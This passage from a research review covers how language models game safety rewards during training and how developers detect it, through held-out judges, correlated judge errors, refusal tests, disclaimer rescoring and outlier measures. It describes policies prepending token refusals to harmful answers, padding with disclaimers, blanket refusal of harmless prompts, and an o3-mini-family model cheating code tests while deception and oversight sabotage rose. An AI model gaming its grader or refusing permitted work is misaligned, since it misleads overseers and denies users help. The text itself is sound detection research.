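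An unrewarded trace can also be inaccurate. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which studies school mathematics without a monitor or an adversary, points out that a model may need its trace to reach an answer even if the derivation in it is wrong.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

It may be possible to reward a trace without specifying what it should contain. Bakker and Anwar (2026), two of the researchers behind *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards mutual information between the trace and the model's output. With Z as the trace and Y as the output, this is

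I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H measures uncertainty. The value is high when reading the trace makes the output much easier to predict. The method needs no safety labels and no monitor, so the policy doesn't learn to satisfy a particular judge.

The researchers tried the training on three models whose traces they had deliberately made less useful, by compressing the reasoning, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose traces they hadn't degraded, the training made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

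This comes closer than SARA or SEAR to rewarding what a monitor needs, but a policy could probably game it too. Copying the planned answer into the trace would make the output easy to predict without explaining the reasons for it. The objective might also do little about harmful reasoning behind refusals. If a policy always gives the same refusal to a prompt, H(Y) is zero, and so is the mutual information, whether the trace before the refusal is harmless or contains a complete plan. The reward could then affect those traces only through comparisons across prompts or what the policy learns on prompts where its answers still vary.

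## How a gamed safety reward is detected

Developers usually watch the average reward during training. It rises whether the policy is becoming safer or exploiting the grader, and it is highest when the exploit works every time. Evidence of gaming therefore has to come from a measurement that isn't used to compute the reward.

In simulated environments, researchers can build in a safety measure that is separate from the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of small grid-based tasks in which the agent can see its reward but not its safety score. Training directly on the visible reward reliably raised it, but the safety score did not improve and sometimes fell. No such score exists for open-ended answers to harmful requests, so developers have to combine several imperfect substitutes.

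### Held-out judges

The most common substitute is a held-out judge, which gives no reward and so can catch tricks that work only on the training grader.

Yao and colleagues detected gaming in their image-and-text models by using Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that gave no reward in these runs, to judge the answers. One of their rewards depended mainly on whether a response contained a refusal phrase and whether the prompt was labeled risky, harmless or ambiguous. The 2-billion-parameter policy's reward rose throughout training, but Qwen3-VL-235B scored its answers 0.98 points lower than the starting model's on a ten-point scale and classified 42.6% of the outputs as reward hacking.

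The average score can rise even when many answers get worse, so it helps to count those answers too. When the reward also compared each answer with a reference answer, the same model's average rose by 0.21 points, but 40% of its answers scored lower than the starting model's.

Yao and colleagues also calculate a Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, the share of hacked outputs among prompts where the trained policy earns a higher training reward than the starting model. In several runs this share exceeded the overall hacking rate, so the reward gains were concentrated on failures. Their conclusion that training created new failures goes a little too far, because the measure doesn't check whether the starting model had already failed on the same prompts. The measure also leaves out ties, such as when a refusal replaces a careful answer and both earn the maximum reward.

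### Why two judges can miss the same harm

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compared the verdicts of a judge model called Jev with human labels. Jev attaches a probability to each verdict. On the test set WildGuardTest, it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30. If the two models' errors were unrelated, it would have missed about three.

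A developer who trained on Jev's verdicts and kept Llama Guard 3 out of training as a check would notice only half of the harmful responses that Jev confidently passes. The two together would miss 5.6% of all harmful responses, compared with about 1.2% if their errors were independent. Training could increase this share, because it moves the policy toward responses that Jev passes.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

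n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table shows the judges' results on 300 pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Each judge had to pick the preferred response, as given by the reference label.

| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.32 | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.82 | 65.3% |
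| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The three most accurate judges came from three companies, but their agreement provides little more evidence than one judge's verdict. Adding weaker open-weight models to the frontier models provided more independent evidence. These judges compared pairs of responses, so the correlations between judges may differ for guard models that label one response at a time.

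The cause of the shared errors is unclear. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where models graded work against written rubrics, general language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The paper lists overly literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training as possible causes, but its data can't separate them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using judges from different model families isn't enough to make their errors independent if they all use the same prompt.

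A held-out judge may need different information from the training judge, as well as different weights. Yao and colleagues gave their held-out judge the prompt's risk label and a reference answer, but the policy, the judge and the model that wrote the references all belong to the Qwen family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and warns that holding a judge out of training doesn't remove this bias. The large Qwen judge in the Qwen3Guard experiment has the same weakness.

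Correlated votes can also make two checkpoints look more different than they are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges each compared 100 pairs of responses. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant difference (z = 2.03), but counting each pair once did not (z = 1.52). The two tests disagreed in this way in up to 28% of such comparisons. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore use the number of prompts as the sample size, rather than the number of votes.

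### What human labels add

Reading the responses on which the two graders disagree shows which grader is wrong more often, but it doesn't reveal harmful responses that both passed, so people also have to read some of the responses on which the graders agree. If they label 100 randomly chosen responses that both graders passed and find none harmful, the true share of harmful ones is probably below 3%.

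The labelled responses should come from the policy being trained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. It recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades. A policy late in training is in effect a different model from the initial one, so labels on the first checkpoint's responses may no longer reflect the judge's errors. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels in which safety judges became substantially less reliable when responses differed from familiar data in several ways at once.

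A small sample can be enough to measure such errors, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better way of combining judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate rules, and their method selected the majority vote every time.

Developers can reuse human labels when the judge changes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, rescoring the existing examples cost $0.14 in judge calls, so developers can afford to check the judge against those labels after every update.

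### Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful

Detecting blanket refusal requires harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench, and a reliable way to recognise refusals. A held-out safety judge can't detect blanket refusal because refusals count as safe.

The developer also needs to test matching harmful prompts, because a policy can get a perfect score on the harmless prompts by answering everything, or on the harmful ones by refusing everything. The more closely the two sets match, the better the comparison shows why the policy refuses. For example, if the words "poison" and "kill" appear equally often in both sets, a policy that refuses whenever it sees those words will have the same refusal rate on each.

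A single test set can miss unnecessary refusals. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, refusals fell on XSTest but rose on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. A test set is also less informative if the model was trained on prompts from it. TARS took harmless training prompts from OR-Bench, so a low refusal rate there would be weaker evidence about that policy than its results on XSTest.

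These sets are often small, so it is important to use the same prompts at every checkpoint. Suppose a policy refuses 10 of 200 harmless prompts early in training and 20 of the same prompts later. A test that treats these as two separate samples gives p ≈ 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If 12 of the prompts are newly refused and only two are newly answered, a paired test on those 14 changes gives p ≈ 0.013.

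Evaluators should count borderline prompts separately. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous prompts to both the training and test sets, the hacking rate rose at every model size for which they give both figures, by between 3 and 9 points in the two smallest models. The increase could come from worse training, a harder test, or both. Refusal rates on any of these sets also don't measure disclaimers or the harmful answers that the policy still gives.

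### Length and variety of responses

Response length is easy to record, and a sudden fall can be the first sign of a problem, as it was in the early TARS runs. A rise is harder to interpret. Miao and colleagues found that a Llama 2 policy trained with a standard reward model wrote much longer answers than one trained with their InfoRM reward model. But length can also grow because of the loss function or because harder problems need more reasoning.

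Plotting the lengths of the reasoning trace and the answer separately, for harmful and for harmless prompts, helps reveal gaming. Shorter answers to harmful prompts may be good refusals, but the same drop on harmless prompts is much more suspicious.

Repeated openings or paragraphs across different prompts are a better warning sign than similar rollouts for a single prompt. Eight rollouts for one harmful prompt may become alike because the policy has learned a sensible response, but answers to unrelated questions shouldn't. Yao and colleagues use a simple version of this check, counting refusals of at most 20 tokens that match a known pattern. Their count would miss a long evasive answer, such as the TARS policy's praise of football.

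### Reading sampled rollouts

Automated measures catch only the failures that someone thought to measure. Reading samples can reveal others, as it did with the stock reassurances in Anthropic's chat models.

Random samples are good for estimating how common a known failure is, but they miss rare ones. If 1% of rollouts contain an exploit, a reader who looks at 50 has about a 39% chance of seeing one. Reading 300 raises the chance to about 95%. Reading the highest-scoring rollouts, or those whose reward has risen most since the start of training, should find exploits sooner, though it can't show how common they are.

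People also need practice to label reasoning traces consistently. For the HarmThoughts benchmark, Kakkar and colleagues used a screening test to select eight of 12 candidates, who then labeled sentences from reasoning traces. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Labeling was difficult partly because the same warning can be genuine or "performative", depending on whether the model then refuses or complies, so a reader who sees only an excerpt could easily mistake one for the other.

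### Rescoring answers without their disclaimers

If a policy has learned to raise its reward by adding disclaimers, removing them should lower the score. A developer could take rollouts from the start and end of training, delete apologies, warnings and helpline numbers, and score the original and edited versions with the training grader. If, for example, the deletions lower the average score by 0.01 for the early rollouts and 0.06 for the late ones, about 0.05 of the policy's improvement depends on the deleted text. Shortening the answers would similarly test whether the score depends on length.

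None of the works discussed here ran this test on a policy trained with a safety reward. The experiments described earlier added apologies and other text to fixed responses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* padded answers with innocuous text, but in a test of instruction-following rather than safety. Its measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the small judge Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for a much stronger MiniMax model.

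The deletions must not remove warnings that users need, since a grader should lower the score of an answer that lacks them. A guard model's "safe" or "unsafe" label may also miss small effects, so the probability behind the label is more useful.

Some changes in score are only noise. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges with policies that were reworded but kept the same meaning, and some verdicts changed. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. A developer therefore has to measure this noise with the exact instructions used in training.

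A grader can pass the test and still be exploitable. Adding an opinion, a claim of authority or a claim of safety to harmful responses rarely changed Jev's verdicts, but Jev still missed 11.2% of harmful responses with high confidence, so its weakness evidently lies elsewhere.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Miao and colleagues' October 2025 paper, which introduced the current version of InfoRM, also uses that model to look for hacked responses. The method assumes that they look unusual compared with what the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

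1. Collect responses from the starting model and from the policy in training, and pass both through InfoRM. Each response becomes a vector, s, of 128 or 256 numbers.
2. Calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of the starting model's vectors. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). A deviation counts for more in directions where the starting model's responses vary little.
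3. Convert d² into a p-value. If the starting model's vectors roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension.
4. Count the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. This share is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

If the test uses 128 dimensions, an ordinary response has a d² of about 128, and the method flags anything above about 168. An unchanged policy would still have a MOP of about 1%, so only a rise above that level suggests gaming. The researchers also transform the vectors to preserve local differences and discard unusual starting responses, which makes the Gaussian assumption more reasonable.

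The tests covered four models and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were consistently farther from the starting model's responses than normal ones were. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, but with InfoRM it remained low. When MOP was used to decide when to stop training, a Llama 2 policy trained on the standard reward did better than one trained with a KL penalty. That result was shown only for two sets of helpfulness prompts.

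The training covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but the policies were chat models that wrote no reasoning traces. These experiments therefore don't show whether the method works on reasoning models, where a developer would also have to decide whether to include the trace in the vector.

GPT-4 also labeled responses for hacking, looking for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant text. These failures are easy to spot, so a method that detects them may still miss a subtle exploit. Outliers in a standard reward model's internal space didn't reliably correspond to hacking, so a developer with an ordinary guard model would have to train an InfoRM before using this method.

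The method might also miss blanket refusal. If the starting model already refused often, another refusal may not look unusual. Conversely, a policy that learned a better way to answer could look like an outlier because the starting model never wrote that way.

### When the reward rises and held-out safety doesn't

Suppose a developer tests a policy on 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless lookalikes, before and after training. The guard used in training passes 75% of the responses to the harmful prompts before training and 85% after. A held-out judge, which we assume is always right, rates 80% of these responses safe both times. A refusal detector flags refusals on 4% of the harmless prompts before training and 30% after.

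Both graders score the same responses, so a difference between training and test prompts can't explain the gap. Refusing every prompt doesn't explain it either, because refusals would have replaced the harmful answers and raised the held-out score to 100%.

Two other explanations fit all three numbers. Before training, the model responded to the harmful prompts with 60 refusals, 100 careful answers and 40 harmful answers. The guard passed every refusal, 80 of the careful answers and 10 of the harmful ones. The policy may have replaced all the careful answers with refusals, which would remove the guard's 20 false alarms and leave the harmful answers unchanged. Or it may have put a refusal phrase in front of the 40 harmful answers, so that the guard now passes 30 of them instead of 10. If it also puts that phrase in front of useful answers to harmless prompts, a detector that matches phrases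 will count those answers as refusals.

| Measurement | Before training | Careful answers became refusals | Token refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training guard passes | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Held-out judge rates safe | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Detector reports refusals of harmless prompts | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Guard passes after removal of token refusals | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Harmful answers among those the guard passes | 10 of 150 | 10 of 170 | 30 of 170 |

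Rescoring the responses, or reading a handful of the supposed refusals, would immediately show whether the policy had started refusing more or had added perfunctory refusals to harmful answers. Human labeling would be slower. In a sample of 50 responses that the guard passed, people would find about three harmful answers in the first case and about nine in the second.

The next table applies the same reasoning to other combinations in which the training reward rises. It assumes that the held-out judge can recognise the relevant change and that its score isn't already close to the maximum.

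| Held-out safety | Refusals of harmless prompts | Unlikely as the main explanation | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Blanket refusal | Real improvement, or an exploit that both graders miss |
| Rises | Rise | A trick that works only on the training grader | Blanket refusal, or a trade-off the developer accepted |
| Flat | Flat | Blanket refusal or a broad safety gain | Disclaimers or a style that only the training grader favours |
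| Flat | Rise | Refusal of everything, or a broad safety gain | Fewer careful answers, or token refusals |
| Falls | Flat or rise | A broad safety gain | Over-optimisation, or a bias in the held-out judge |

Safety scores can rise while refusals stay flat because both graders share the same blind spots, or because harmful reasoning precedes safe answers and both graders score only the final answer. So even though this is the most reassuring combination of results, a developer who sees it still has reason to pay for human labels and check the reasoning traces.

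### What developers have reported

Developers have published a few accounts of how they find and correct gaming, but none fully covers a reasoning model's safety reward. Anthropic reported stock phrases in chat models. The Qwen Team reported blanket refusals in an experiment to test Qwen3Guard, and DeepSeek's warning about long training on preference rewards isn't specific to safety.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a reasoning model in the o3-mini family that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat the tests that check its programs. The reward was for code rather than safety, but the researchers also measured two behaviours outside the programming reward, deception about tools and sabotage of oversight. Both increased over training in the cheating model and decreased in a baseline model that almost never tried to cheat.

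None of these accounts describes both how a released reasoning model gamed a safety reward during its main training run and how the developer noticed and what the developer changed. There are too few accounts to show whether such cases are rare. Outsiders could judge better if developers published held-out safety scores and refusal rates on harmless prompts at several checkpoints, since the final model's scores alone can't show when the reward began to diverge from these measures.
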